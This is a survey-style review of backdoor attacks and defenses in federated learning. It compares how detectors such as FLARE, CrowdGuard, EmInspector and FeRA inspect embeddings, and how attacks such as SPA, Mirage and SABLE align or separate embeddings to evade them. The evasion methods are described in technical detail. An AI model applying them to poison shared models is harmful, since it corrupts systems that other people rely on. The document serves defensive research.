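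The experiments covered three image datasets and two text datasets, with zero to four attackers among ten clients. With evenly distributed data, the method caught every attacker and flagged 1.4% of honest clients. With mildly uneven data, it missed 0.6% of attackers and flagged 1.6% of honest clients. When four of the ten clients attacked in every round, the backdoor succeeded at most 4.9% of the time. The attackers on the image datasets did not try to hide. They poisoned 20% of their data and trained for ten passes instead of the honest clients' five, which probably made their models easier to spot.

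### Every layer, on the clients' own data

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß et al., 2024) raises two objections to FLARE. A server usually has no suitable data, and an attacker who knows which layer the server inspects can keep that layer normal and hide the backdoor in others. In CrowdGuard, the clients therefore examine one another's models, layer by layer, using their own training data. A local model can reveal private information about its training data, so the clients' checks run inside trusted execution environments, the protected parts of a processor that FL-PBM also uses. CrowdGuard is intended for institutions such as hospitals, whose computers are likely to have these environments.

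Each client's protected program runs the client's data through all the local models and the current global model and records the output of every layer. For each image and layer it measures how far a local model's output has moved from the global model's. It divides this distance by the corresponding distance for the client's own model, which serves as an honest reference. If the ratio is $r$, the program stores

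$$\operatorname{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2$$

Squaring exaggerates large deviations. If the client's own model has moved by 2, a model that has moved by 2.2 gets a value of 0.01 and one that has moved by 4 gets 1. The program computes these values separately for Euclidean and cosine distance, and averages them over the images of each class.

The program then uses principal component analysis to reduce each model to a single number. If no model is poisoned, the numbers above the median should be scattered in much the same way as those below it. The program checks this by testing the mean, the variance and the whole distribution, and it also looks for outliers. If it finds a difference or an outlier, it splits the models into two clusters, rejects the smaller one and tests the remaining models again. This lets it find several different backdoors in one round.

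Each client sends the server a list of the models it accepts. Malicious clients can corrupt their lists by giving the program misleading data. The server therefore sorts the lists into two clusters, keeps the larger cluster and adopts the most common list in it. If the server instead took a simple majority vote on each model and 49% of the voters were malicious, a few mistakes by honest clients could let a poisoned model through.

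Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard achieved perfect detection in almost every test, with no honest client excluded. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, nine of 20 clients were malicious. Other tests had up to 49 attackers among 100 clients, and one had six honest and four malicious clients who each held a different class. In a single-round comparison, the backdoor succeeded 80% of the time without a defense, 100% with Krum and 0% with CrowdGuard. Clean accuracy with CrowdGuard was 62.0%, the same as without an attack. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average.

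The one exception was the first round of training from random weights, when the clients accepted every poisoned model. This did no lasting harm, because the backdoor did not take hold and detection was perfect from the next round on. A more important limitation is that every malicious model tested had a local backdoor that worked 100% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about attackers who submit weak backdoors and strengthen them over many rounds.

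Examining every layer closes the loophole that Rieger and colleagues found in FLARE. They also argue that an attacker cannot avoid changing some neurons' behavior. That is true for triggered inputs, but the attacker with the yellow-square unit changes no layer's output on clean inputs.

### Poisoned models that agree too well

*EmInspector* starts from the opposite observation to FLARE's. It concerns self-supervised learning, in which clients without labels train an encoder to turn images into embeddings. The training makes the embeddings of two altered versions of the same image similar and those of different images dissimilar. Someone later adds a classifier, using a small labeled dataset.

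Without labels, an attacker cannot simply relabel stop signs. Instead, the attacker picks a reference image $x_r$ from the target class and trains the encoder $h$ to maximize

$$\lambda_1\big[s(h(x \oplus g),\, h(x_r)) + s(h(x_r),\, h_0(x_r))\big] + \lambda_2\, s(h(x),\, h_0(x))$$

averaged over the client's images $x$. Here $s$ is cosine similarity and $h_0$ is a clean encoder, usually an earlier global model. The first term pulls triggered images toward the reference image. The second keeps the reference image where the clean encoder puts it, and the third does the same for ordinary images.

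The malicious clients share a target and a clean encoder, and they pull their embeddings toward the same points. Honest clients share neither, and their training randomly alters the images in many ways, so their embeddings scatter. The paper gives a geometric argument. Suppose two malicious encoders give the reference image the same embedding, and each places a clean image's embedding 40 degrees from it. The clean image's two embeddings can then be at most 80 degrees apart. If the backdoor pulls both to within 20 degrees of the reference, they can be at most 40 degrees apart. This argument only limits how much malicious models can disagree, so the claim that honest models disagree more than malicious ones rests on measurements.

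The server takes up to 100 unlabeled images. For each image, it adds up the cosine similarities between each client's embedding and all the other clients' embeddings. A client gets a point if its sum is at least as high as both the mean and the median over all clients, and loses a point otherwise. The server excludes every client whose total is above zero.

The tests used 25 clients, 20% of them malicious, of whom the server selected ten in each round. The same study also ran FLARE. These are the attack success rates with a trigger that all attackers shared:

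| Defense | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before the attack | 13.0% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| None, after the attack | 96.9% | 99.5% | 75.3% |
| FLARE | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| EmInspector | 17.7% | 8.8% | 0.2% |

In the tests with defenses, the attackers also spent one of their ten training passes on honest training to hide better. FLARE still seems to have helped them, most clearly on CIFAR-100.

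EmInspector detected every malicious client on CIFAR-10, whether they made up 10% or 40% of the total. Ten clean images were enough for detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 were enough on STL-10. Photos of traffic signs worked even for models that weren't trained on any. But EmInspector can also flag honest clients, because it compares clients with their own average and some will always lie above it. With no attackers present, the server excluded 35% of honest clients, although clean accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.6%. It excluded 20% of honest clients when 10% of all clients were malicious, and none when 40% were.

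*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) makes a related claim about ordinary supervised training. Its defense, FeRA, measures how each client has changed the embeddings of 64 clean images since the start of the round. If the rows of $H_k$ and $H_0$ are these embeddings in the local and the global model, the change is $H_k - H_0$. The server calculates the overall size of this change and its largest variance in any direction, $\sigma_k$. If a client shifts all 64 embeddings by the same vector, the overall size can be large, but $\sigma_k$ is zero.

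In Obioma and colleagues' experiments, malicious clients' changes varied 68% less on average than honest clients' changes along the five main directions. They attribute this to the attacker's need for reliability. A backdoor has to survive many rounds of averaging, so the model must map triggered inputs to a stable, narrow region. But that explanation concerns triggered inputs, and the 64 images are clean. Another possible reason is that attackers who try to stay close to the global model change less.

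FeRA has two filters. The consistency filter flags a client that meets three conditions:

- A weighted combination of $\sigma_k$ and the size of the change is in the lower half of the clients.
- The similarity between its parameters and the global model's is also in the lower half.
- Its similarity to the client most like it is in the top 40%.

If these three conditions were unrelated, one in ten honest clients would meet them all by chance. The server therefore keeps flagged updates but reduces them to a tenth of their size.

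The norm-inflation filter flags clients whose $\sigma_k$ is far above the median. Despite its name, the filter measures the change in the embeddings, not the length of the update. FeRA therefore treats $\sigma_k$ as suspicious when it is low (if the other two conditions hold) and when it is extremely high.

In a test with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, the paper's defense reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 92.8% to 2.2%, compared with 15.1% for FLAME. The attacks began after 2,000 clean rounds. Using CIFAR-100 images as the probe set raised one attack's success rate only from 1.4% to 3.6%, so the server does not need images from the clients' own task. When the clients' data were extremely uneven, the average over eight attacks rose to 7.6%.

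Obioma and colleagues also tested the filters separately:

| Defense | Neurotoxin attack | Anticipate attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Consistency filter | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| Both filters | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Neurotoxin makes backdoors last by placing them in parameters that change slowly. An attacker using Anticipate plans updates around what other clients are likely to do and deliberately adds variation. The consistency filter alone did not work against Anticipate, so only some backdoor attacks have low variation.

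### Too far or too close?

FLARE and representational dissimilarity analysis treat a client as suspicious if its model differs too much from the others, while EmInspector does so if the model is too similar to them. CrowdGuard and FeRA can flag deviations in either direction.

A simple example shows how both observations can be right. Suppose honest training moves the embedding of a clean image by a distance of 1 from its place in the global model, in a different and unrelated direction for each client. Honest models then lie $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$ apart. An attacker whose training moves the embedding by $a$ in yet another direction lies $\sqrt{1 + a^2}$ from each honest model:

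| Attacker moves the embedding by | Distance to each honest model | Appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24 | too different |
| 1 | 1.41 | normal |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | too similar |

The attacker who moves the embedding by 0.3 is every honest client's nearest neighbor. If MMD ranks the models in the same order, FLARE will give this attacker nine votes and the nine honest clients an average of 4.6 each, so the attacker will control about 90% of the new global model. This may be what happened in the self-supervised tests, where the attack rewarded clients for keeping clean embeddings in place. EmInspector would make the opposite mistake with the attacker who moves the embedding by 2. A defense that checks both directions catches both of these attackers but still misses the one who moves the embedding by 1.

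The direction therefore seems to depend on what the attacker optimizes and how much honest clients vary. In FLARE's main tests, a single attacker faced honest clients with very similar data, so the attacker's second training goal stood out. Obioma and colleagues emphasize honest clients with varied data, which make an attacker look less varied by comparison. But FeRA also worked with evenly distributed data, so differences in client data cannot be the whole explanation. Obioma and colleagues compared FeRA with seven other defenses but not with FLARE, so the disagreement about supervised training remains unresolved.

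The five defenses also differ in what they require:

| Defense | Data | Who computes | Share of attackers | Attacker who knows the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 7 to 10 clean records | Server | Under half, weaker from about 30% | Tested |
| Representational dissimilarity analysis | 100 clean inputs per class | Server | Under half, tested up to 40% | Discussed in theory |
| CrowdGuard | Clients' own training data | Clients, in protected hardware; server combines their votes | Under half, tested up to 49% | Tested |
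| EmInspector | 10 to 100 unlabeled images | Server | Under half | Tested |
| FeRA | 64 clean images, possibly from another task | Server | Under half, at most 40% in any round of the tests | Tested |

All five need access to individual local models. Ordinary secure aggregation prevents this access, but CrowdGuard avoids the conflict by keeping the models inside protected hardware on both the server and the clients.

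The tests in the last column vary in difficulty. To attack FLARE, Wang and colleagues trained the malicious model with a penalty for differences between its mean embeddings and an estimate of the honest ones. The attacker got above-average trust in two of 20 rounds, but the backdoor failed in both. Rieger and colleagues tested CrowdGuard against attackers who stayed close to the global model and others who imitated the layer outputs of an honestly trained model, and it caught both. Against EmInspector, the attackers used different reference images or different clean encoders, and their success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed below 16%. None of these attackers trained directly to lower the similarity score that the server used to judge them.

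## How can an attacker keep the distance small, and what does it cost?

A malicious client controls its own training, so it can train the model to keep an embedding distance small. It first has to choose which distance. Once the model reads stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, their mean embedding $\mu_T$ has one distance to clean stop signs (the source class) and another to clean speed-limit signs (the target class). By the triangle inequality, the two cannot both be small:

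$$\lVert \mu_T - \mu_{\text{source}} \rVert + \lVert \mu_T - \mu_{\text{target}} \rVert \ \ge\ \lVert \mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{target}} \rVert$$

In the stop-sign example, the clean means are (3,0) and (0,3.5), which lie 4.61 apart. These are three places where an attacker could put the triggered signs:

| Attacker's aim | Mean of triggered stop signs | Distance to clean stop signs | Distance to clean speed-limit signs |
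|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | (0,3) | 4.24 | 0.50 |
| Stay as close as possible to stop signs | (1.5,1.5) | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Match speed-limit signs | (0,3.5) | 4.61 | 0 |

Given the last layer's weights, a backdoor that always works must produce a distance of at least 2.12. If the attacker makes the triggered embeddings match those of speed-limit signs perfectly, they end up further from the stop-sign embeddings than an ordinary backdoor's do. To shrink both distances, the attacker would have to move the two classes closer together relative to their spread, and the model would then confuse ordinary signs more often.

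### Penalizing the distance during training

Federated attackers who add a penalty for standing out typically apply it to weights, according to *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (2022). Against a defense that examines embeddings, the attacker can add an embedding distance $d$ to the losses on clean and triggered data instead:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{backdoor}} + \lambda\, d$$

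If $d$ is the distance to the source class, the last two terms conflict. Suppose there are only two classes, clean stop signs have a margin of 4, and the weight difference has length 2. A trigger that moves the embedding by $D$ in the best direction gives the target class a lead of $2D - 4$, so the attacker minimizes

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{4 - 2D}\right) + \lambda D$$

At the minimum, the model still gives the source class a probability of $\lambda/2$:

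| Weight of the penalty, $\lambda$ | Probability of the target class | Distance $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 3.47 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.55 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 1.45 |

A mild penalty only lowers the model's confidence in the attacker's target label. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the sticker no longer changes the model's prediction. Real signs have different margins, so the success rate would fall gradually. A federated attacker also has less room to raise $\lambda$ than the table suggests, because averaging with honest clients' models shrinks the shift and can erase the target label's lead if it is small.

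If $d$ is the distance to the target class, the conflict disappears, because moving the triggered signs' embeddings in among those of the speed-limit signs lowers both $d$ and the backdoor loss. Qi and colleagues note that by 2022, attackers who control training had made poisoned and clean embeddings indistinguishable. One of the attacks they cite uses maximum mean discrepancy as its penalty.

The attacker can also penalize differences between clients' embeddings of clean inputs, which FLARE and CrowdGuard examine. This penalty need not weaken the backdoor, but the attacker can calculate it only on data it holds. Rieger and colleagues consider this the main reason CrowdGuard still caught attackers who adapted to it, because other clients check each model on their own data. Attackers who imitated the layer outputs of an honest model were easier to identify than those who only stayed close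 to the global model's weights.

### Matching the target class

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, built a federated attack around the distance to the target class. The malicious client does not train its model to output the target label for triggered images. It trains the model to give them embeddings like those of the target class, and the label follows from the position. The objective has two parts:

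$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{utility}}$$

The attacker trains the model to reduce the sliced Wasserstein distance between the embeddings of triggered images and those of target-class images, while keeping the embeddings of clean images close to those the current global model produces. The attacker also tunes the trigger so that it already shifts the global model's predictions toward the target class.

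In the main test, one of 100 clients was malicious and attacked during a window of 100 rounds. The server picked ten clients per round, so it selected the attacker only about ten times. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at the end of training:

| Defense | Ordinary attack | A3FL | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.03% | 98.86% | 99.91% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.40% | 96.03% | 99.96% |
| FLAME | 0.26% | 98.60% | 99.92% |
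| BackdoorIndicator | 3.51% | 53.90% | 98.31% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute SPA's success to alignment, but trigger tuning may explain part of it. A3FL also tunes its trigger but does not align embeddings, and it got past Multi-Krum and FLAME almost as well as SPA did. Alignment made a clear difference only against BackdoorIndicator, which relies on triggered inputs being outliers in the target class. Even that advantage was inconsistent. On CIFAR-100, A3FL succeeded 98.28% of the time against BackdoorIndicator, and SPA 98.99%. Zhu and colleagues also used random noise as BackdoorIndicator's stand-in images. Li and Dai had found that noise leads the server to reject far more honest updates than real photos do, so a server using real photos might have resisted the attacks better.

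Alignment is expensive on its own. Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed:

| Version of the attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 80.76% | 17.94% |
| Alignment and utility term | 89.22% | 68.05% |
| Full attack with tuned trigger | 92.55% | 99.91% |

Pulling triggered images toward the target class also pulls the target class toward them, which distorts what the model has learned about ordinary images. Without the utility term, clean accuracy stayed below 84% even when the attacker tuned the trigger, and any server with a few test images would detect such a drop. Fixed triggers are hard to align because they don't resemble anything in the target class. A fixed pixel pattern succeeded only 53.97% of the time, compared with 97.9% for a tuned one.

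The attack's success rate also depended on the distance used to align the embeddings. When the researchers replaced the sliced Wasserstein distance, the rate was 94.58% with cosine similarity and 88.79% with a Euclidean penalty. They attribute the Euclidean result to matching individual embeddings, which damages important entries.

It is less certain how close the triggered images came to the target class, because the evidence consists of t-SNE plots, which do not preserve distances. The triggered images still formed their own cluster next to the target class in one plot, but lay well within the target class in another. Alignment may therefore leave a difference that a defender could measure with the right inputs.

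None of the six defenses in the main comparison compares clients' embeddings, and FLARE, CrowdGuard and SABRE-FL are not included. SPA's utility term might make the attack easier for some embedding-comparing defenses to detect. The term holds clean embeddings in place, so the malicious model could look too similar to the others. That similarity might expose it to EmInspector or FeRA but help it evade FLARE.

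### Triggers that the model already responds to

Tuning the trigger shrinks a different version of the distance, $\Delta D_k$, which is how much the distance changes from the global model before the round to the client's local model. If the attacker searches for a pattern that already pushes images toward the target class in the global model, $\Delta D_k$ is small, as with the heavy noise pattern in the earlier example. The full distance $D$ and the shift in the triggered image's class scores both stay large.

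*Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for several attackers who have different target classes and do not cooperate. With ordinary backdoors, these attackers interfere with one another because the embeddings of their triggered images lie in similar places outside every class, and usually only one attacker succeeds. In the paper's attack, Mirage, each attacker trains a small detector to distinguish triggered images from clean images of the target class, then adjusts the trigger until the detector can no longer tell the two apart. A second loss term pushes each triggered image's embedding away from that of its own clean version, to keep the triggered embedding well inside the target class. Triggered embeddings therefore move closer to the target class and farther from the source class.

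Mirage's average success rate was above 97%, and it was still above 90% after 900 rounds. Li and colleagues chose a detector over direct alignment because they expected alignment to disrupt the relations among clean classes. SPA's experiments support this for alignment without a utility term. When SPA used that term and a tuned trigger, three attackers with different targets could succeed at the same time. Their average success rate under the BackdoorIndicator defense was 98.26%, compared with 28.76% for the ordinary attack.

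The trigger depends on the model, so the attacker needs a recent global model to tune it. The attacker must also be able to apply the resulting pattern to the input, which is easier in an image file than in a physical scene. Part of the attack's success may have little to do with the backdoor. Faint noise can often make a clean network misclassify an image, and SPA does not report the tuned trigger's success rate on a model that nobody attacked. If the trigger works on such a model, removing the malicious client will not stop it from working.

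### Leaving some labels correct

An attacker who can only supply data cannot add a penalty to the training objective, but Qi and colleagues showed that they can still bring poisoned and clean embeddings closer together. In both of their attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to extra images and keeps the true labels. The model can then no longer fit the data by relying on the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with other features of the image. This weakens the backdoor, and the attacker compensates by using faint or partial triggers in the training data and a stronger one when attacking the finished model.

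The attacks adapt two familiar triggers, a faint overlay and a set of small patches. All three columns below are for CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabeled images. The silhouette score here compares the poisoned and clean images of the target class:

| | Ordinary overlay | Adapted overlay | Adapted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no defense | 89.0% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Silhouette score | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
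| Poisoned images that spectral signatures removed | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Poisoned images that SPECTRE removed | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Attack success rate after SPECTRE and retraining | 5.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

The other established attacks in the study scored between 0.29 and 0.47. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but the success rate fell by an amount that depended on how many correctly labeled triggered images the attacker added. Without these images, the overlay attack succeeded 89.0% of the time and SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the mislabeled images. With 200, the success rate was 74.1% and SPECTRE removed none. Adding more only lowered the success rate further, to 56.5% with 450.

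The patch attack's success rate varies widely, even though the attack seems to have almost no drawbacks in this table. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a success rate of 92.2% with 0.3% of the training images poisoned, but 30.1% with 5% poisoned. On CIFAR-100, with 0.3% poisoned, the rate was only 3.0%. The attack is also easier to detect on some data. On German traffic signs, the spectral signatures defense removed 74.4% of the poisoned images, although it also removed a quarter of the clean ones.

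Qi and colleagues reduced the separation but did not eliminate it. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, using labels for which images were poisoned, to find the boundary that best divided the two groups. The groups were much closer than in ordinary attacks, but their distributions still differed. A defender doesn't have those labels and so cannot find the boundary this way. The attack also becomes easier to detect as the attacker poisons more data. With around 1,000 mislabeled images, the defenses began to find them again, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the model learning a strong signal for any pattern that appears often enough in training.

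These attacks reduce the distance between poisoned training images and the target class, but they do not remove the minimum distance to the source class. The scores in the table come from training images with weakened triggers, so they may also understate how far the finished attack moves embeddings. A server that managed to obtain the full trigger would probably measure a larger shift.

In federated learning, such data-only attacks matter most where protected hardware runs the client's training and the attacker can change only the images. A client that controls its own training has stronger options. The same method can still improve a trigger designed for federated attacks, in which different clients contribute scattered pixels. In a centralized test, SPECTRE and retraining cut that attack's success rate from 87.7% to 2.4%. With correctly labeled triggered images added, the success rate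 started lower, at 73.8%, but was still 62.5% after the defense.

### Pushing the embeddings apart

Some attackers do the opposite and make the distance to the source class larger. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, present such an attack, called SABLE. It uses triggers that could occur in real photos. In one task, the model classifies people's hair color, and the attacker wants it to answer "black" for anyone wearing sunglasses. The malicious clients use an image-editing model to add sunglasses to their photos, so they have a clean and a triggered version of the same face. If $h(x)$ and $h(x \oplus g)$ are the two embeddings, the training objective includes the penalty

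$$\max\left\{0,\ \delta - \lVert h(x) - h(x \oplus g) \rVert^2\right\}$$

which disappears once the squared distance reaches $\delta$. Another penalty keeps the malicious model's weights close to the global model's. The attack thus hides from defenses that compare weights and makes no attempt to hide the effect of the trigger on embeddings.

The researchers compared SABLE with a baseline that used the same sunglasses but neither penalty. Two of eight clients were malicious, and all clients took part in every round. These are the results on CelebA, a set of photos of celebrities, with a ResNet-18 network:

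| Defense | Success, baseline | Success, SABLE | Clean accuracy, baseline | Clean accuracy, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 81.3% | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% | 89.9% | 79.5% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% | 86.3% | 82.6% |

FilterFL tries to extract and exclude the backdoor components of updates without using any data. SABLE gained most against FilterFL and Multi-Krum, and nothing against FLAME. Under Multi-Krum it also lost ten percentage points of clean accuracy, which a server that tests its model could notice. With a different network, VGG-16, SABLE reached 94.5% under Multi-Krum, compared with 79.1% for the baseline, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher.

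SABLE's results can't be attributed to the separation penalty alone, because SABLE also restrains the weights and avoids changing the parameters that matter most for clean images. But when Herath and colleagues varied the penalty's strength under the trimmed mean, a moderate penalty raised the success rate and a very strong one lowered it, so some separation appears to help.

In a plot of the embeddings, more triggered faces overlapped the target class under SABLE than under the baseline attack. Pushing triggered images away from their clean versions, while also rewarding the target label, evidently moved them toward the target class. SABLE and SPA are therefore more alike than their objectives suggest. A server that measured $D$ with sunglasses as the trigger would probably detect SABLE easily, but one that looked for a second cluster within the target class might find it harder to detect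 than the baseline. None of the defenses in the table makes either measurement, so the large distance did not help them.

Comparing embeddings without the trigger may not help much either. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tests defenses for federated models that detect network intrusions, including RepGuard, which weights clients by the similarity of their representations. The tests include an attacker who adapts to the defense. RepGuard held the backdoor's success rate to 10% when the trigger was small, but with strong triggers the rate was about 95% under every defense. A strong trigger changes the input more, but its effect does not appear when a server examines only clean records. The paper concludes that knowledge of the trigger, rather than the scoring of representations, suppresses the backdoor.

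Separation can also help a backdoor last. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that ordinary triggers tie the backdoor too closely to the main task, so honest clients' updates dilute it. Its attack tunes the trigger to widen the gap between the model's performance on poisoned and clean examples. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, say SPA lasts because it makes the backdoor part of the main task. Their experiments don't settle this, because A3FL lasted about as long without aligning the embeddings. Tuning the trigger may matter more for durability than whether the embeddings move together or apart.

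### When the defender controls the training

Attackers who supply only data also cannot be sure what the defender's model will learn from it. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind SPA) exploits this in a defense for centralized training. The defender adds a short branch to the network, running from the input straight to the classifier. A trigger is usually simpler than the features that distinguish real objects, so the short branch learns it first. Extra terms in the training objective then push the two branches to represent and classify each image differently, which discourages the main branch from learning the trigger too. After training, the defender deletes the short branch. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 90.8% with both branches but without those terms, and 0.5% with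 the terms included.

This defense relies on poisoned images differing from clean ones, so the researchers also tested an attacker who tries to remove the difference. The attacker adds faint noise that keeps each triggered image's embedding similar to that of its clean version. This in effect penalizes the distance to the source class. The attack succeeded 80.84% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 75.58%. Ordinary attacks on the same network left clean accuracy at about 90%, and most of them succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is consistent with the conflict between a working backdoor and a small distance to the source class, but the attacker optimized for only ten passes over the data, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

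The defense cut the attack's success rate to 1.90% and raised clean accuracy to 90.03%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the attacker's objective had enforced the similarity, and little of it carried over when the defender trained a new model without that objective. The defense reduced the success rates of two other adaptive attacks even further, to 0% for one that made the poisoned images slower to learn and 0.01% for one that made them hard for the short branch to learn.

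A federated server cannot use this defense, because malicious clients train their own models. The defense's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who control training. The defense could work in federated learning if protected hardware on each client ran the whole training program, including the extra branch, and reported only the finished model.

Even without such hardware, an attacker who takes part only occasionally needs its backdoor to survive training by honest clients. They train without the attacker's objective, so triggered embeddings could drift away from the target class between attacks. In one test with three malicious clients and no defense, SPA's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack ended. The backdoor survived honest training, but the test did not measure whether triggered embeddings stayed as close to the target class.

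## When does an honest client look like an attacker?

Defenses that compare clients treat unusual embeddings as a warning sign, but an honest client can also produce them if its data are unusual. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) uses the term "label skew" for differences in how often each class appears in clients' data, such as when a rural driver rarely passes a stop sign. With feature skew, the same class looks different from client to client, for example because cameras render colors differently or countries use different sign designs.

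Label skew alone can outweigh an attack. In the stop-sign example, clean stop signs have a mean embedding of (3,0) and clean speed-limit signs have a mean of (0,3.5). Suppose the server compares the average embedding of all the signs each client holds:

| Client | Average embedding | Distance from the first client |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, half stop signs | (1.5, 1.75) | 0 |
| Honest, 90% stop signs | (2.7, 0.35) | 1.84 |
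| Malicious, half the images labeled "speed limit" are stickered stop signs | (1.5, 1.625) | 0.125 |

The honest client with many stop signs stands out almost 15 times as much as the attacker. Comparing only images labeled "speed limit" removes the effect of the class mix but not the effect of the camera. The attacker's average embedding for that label is off by 0.25, and a camera that shifts every embedding by 0.5 would move an honest client's average twice as far.

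Feeding the same probe set through every model removes differences between the inputs, but the models still differ. If a client has no stop signs in its data, its training does nothing to keep stop-sign embeddings in place, so they can drift while the model learns other classes. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that inputs the models classified correctly had similar feature distributions across clients, while the features of misclassified inputs varied widely. A server might therefore get fewer false alarms by using only probe inputs that every model classifies correctly. That paper is about fairness, though, and a backdoor's side effects may be strongest on the inputs this filter would discard.

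An honest client can also look like an attacker when a defense compares weights. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) compares the last layer of each client's model with that of the previous global model. As the clients' data became more varied, honest clients' weights became less similar to the global model's, and can end up less similar than a malicious client's.

### Digits and drawings from different sources

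Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DoBlock*, tested defenses on clients whose images came from different sources, which they call domain skew. One dataset, Digits, combines handwritten digits from two collections with house numbers and synthetic digits. The other, PACS, combines paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. There were 20 clients, divided equally among the sources, and 40% of the clients in each source were malicious. They poisoned half their data and attacked during the last 100 of 200 rounds. These are the average attack success rates:

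| Defense | Digits | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 98.6% | 100% |
| FLAME | 95.9% | 100% |
| Multi-metric defense (Manhattan, Euclidean and cosine) | 33.4% | 99.5% |
| MASA | 34.9% | 12.0% |
| DoBlock | 0.7% | 2.2% |

MASA, which looks for backdoored models by making each model unlearn, did best among the existing defenses on PACS, but it cut clean accuracy there from 85.8% to 77.6%.

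Honest clients with sketches sent the updates that differed most from the rest, so the FLAME and Multi-Krum filters probably kept discarding these clients. Under FLAME, clean accuracy rose from 90.6% to 99.7% on photos but fell from 88.9% to 41.7% on sketches. Multi-Krum produced a similar pattern.

The experiment does not isolate domain skew, because the clients also had uneven class mixes and 40% is a large share of attackers. The filters did not always fail. When the attackers split the trigger among themselves, the success rate under FLAME was only 7.0% on PACS. None of the defenses in the table measures an embedding distance, so the results provide little direct evidence about FLARE or CrowdGuard. But Tan and colleagues also plotted embeddings with t-SNE, and ordinary handwritten digits formed ten clear clusters, while two classes from the mixed dataset overlapped.

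DoBlock doesn't try to detect attackers. Each client keeps its classifier to itself and shares only a small network, the domain infuser, which changes the style of an image (its brightness, contrast or texture) before classification. The infuser guesses which source the image came from and then scales and shifts its features:

$$\tilde x = \gamma_z \odot h^{(2)}(x) + \beta_z$$

Here $h^{(2)}(x)$ is the output of the infuser's second layer, and the factors $\gamma_z$ and $\beta_z$ depend on the source. Each client first trains the infuser with its classifier frozen, then the classifier with the infuser frozen. The server averages only the infusers, so a malicious classifier never reaches other clients.

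This defeats much of the purpose of federated learning, because clients no longer learn a common classifier. Accuracy fell as the researchers divided the data among more clients. The eight attacks they tested were also designed for ordinary federated learning. An attacker could instead train the infuser to turn images of stop signs with stickers into images that resemble speed-limit signs, which might fool an honest client's classifier.

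### Clients that share a frozen backbone

Clients increasingly start from a large pretrained model, freeze its backbone (the part that computes embeddings) and train only a small classifier, or head, on top. All clients then compute the same embedding for the same image, as in SABRE-FL, but their data and heads still differ.

*FedRACE* (Yan, Yang and Du, 2025) presents a defense for this setting. Each client inserts a small projection layer between the backbone and the head. It trains the head with an ordinary classification loss, then trains the projection with a triplet loss, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. This makes the classes more compact and easier to compare across clients.

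Slides by Du, Yan and Yang describe how the server then checks the heads. It feeds shared representations of each class through every client's head and calculates a deviance score from terms of the form $-2\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the head gives the class. A probability of 0.9 contributes 0.2, and a probability of 0.1 contributes 4.6. The server sorts the clients by score, tries every cutoff between honest and malicious clients, and chooses the one with the lowest upper bound on the error rate. It repeats this on random subsets and rejects a client only if most runs flag it.

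On CIFAR-100, Food-101 and Tiny ImageNet, FedRACE detected up to 99.3% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.2% of honest ones. Clean accuracy was 76–77% on CIFAR-100. Attacks succeeded up to 40% of the time against competing defenses.

Unlike SABRE-FL, FedRACE examines the part of the model that the attacker trains. But it uses representations of ordinary classes, and a head with a well-hidden backdoor could classify them all correctly. Honest clients can also score badly, because a head trained without any stop signs will probably give "stop" a low probability.

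### Where to set the threshold

The simplest way for a detector to turn scores into decisions is a fixed cut-off, such as BackdoorIndicator's 95%. If no attacker is present, a fixed cut-off may flag nobody or nearly everybody, depending on how well it suits the task. Dao and colleagues tested defenses in rounds without malicious clients, keeping each close to its original settings. BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1% of honest updates, while FLAME, which clusters updates instead of using a fixed cut-off, flagged 39.3%. Clean accuracy was 61.3% with BackdoorIndicator and 72.6% with FLAME.

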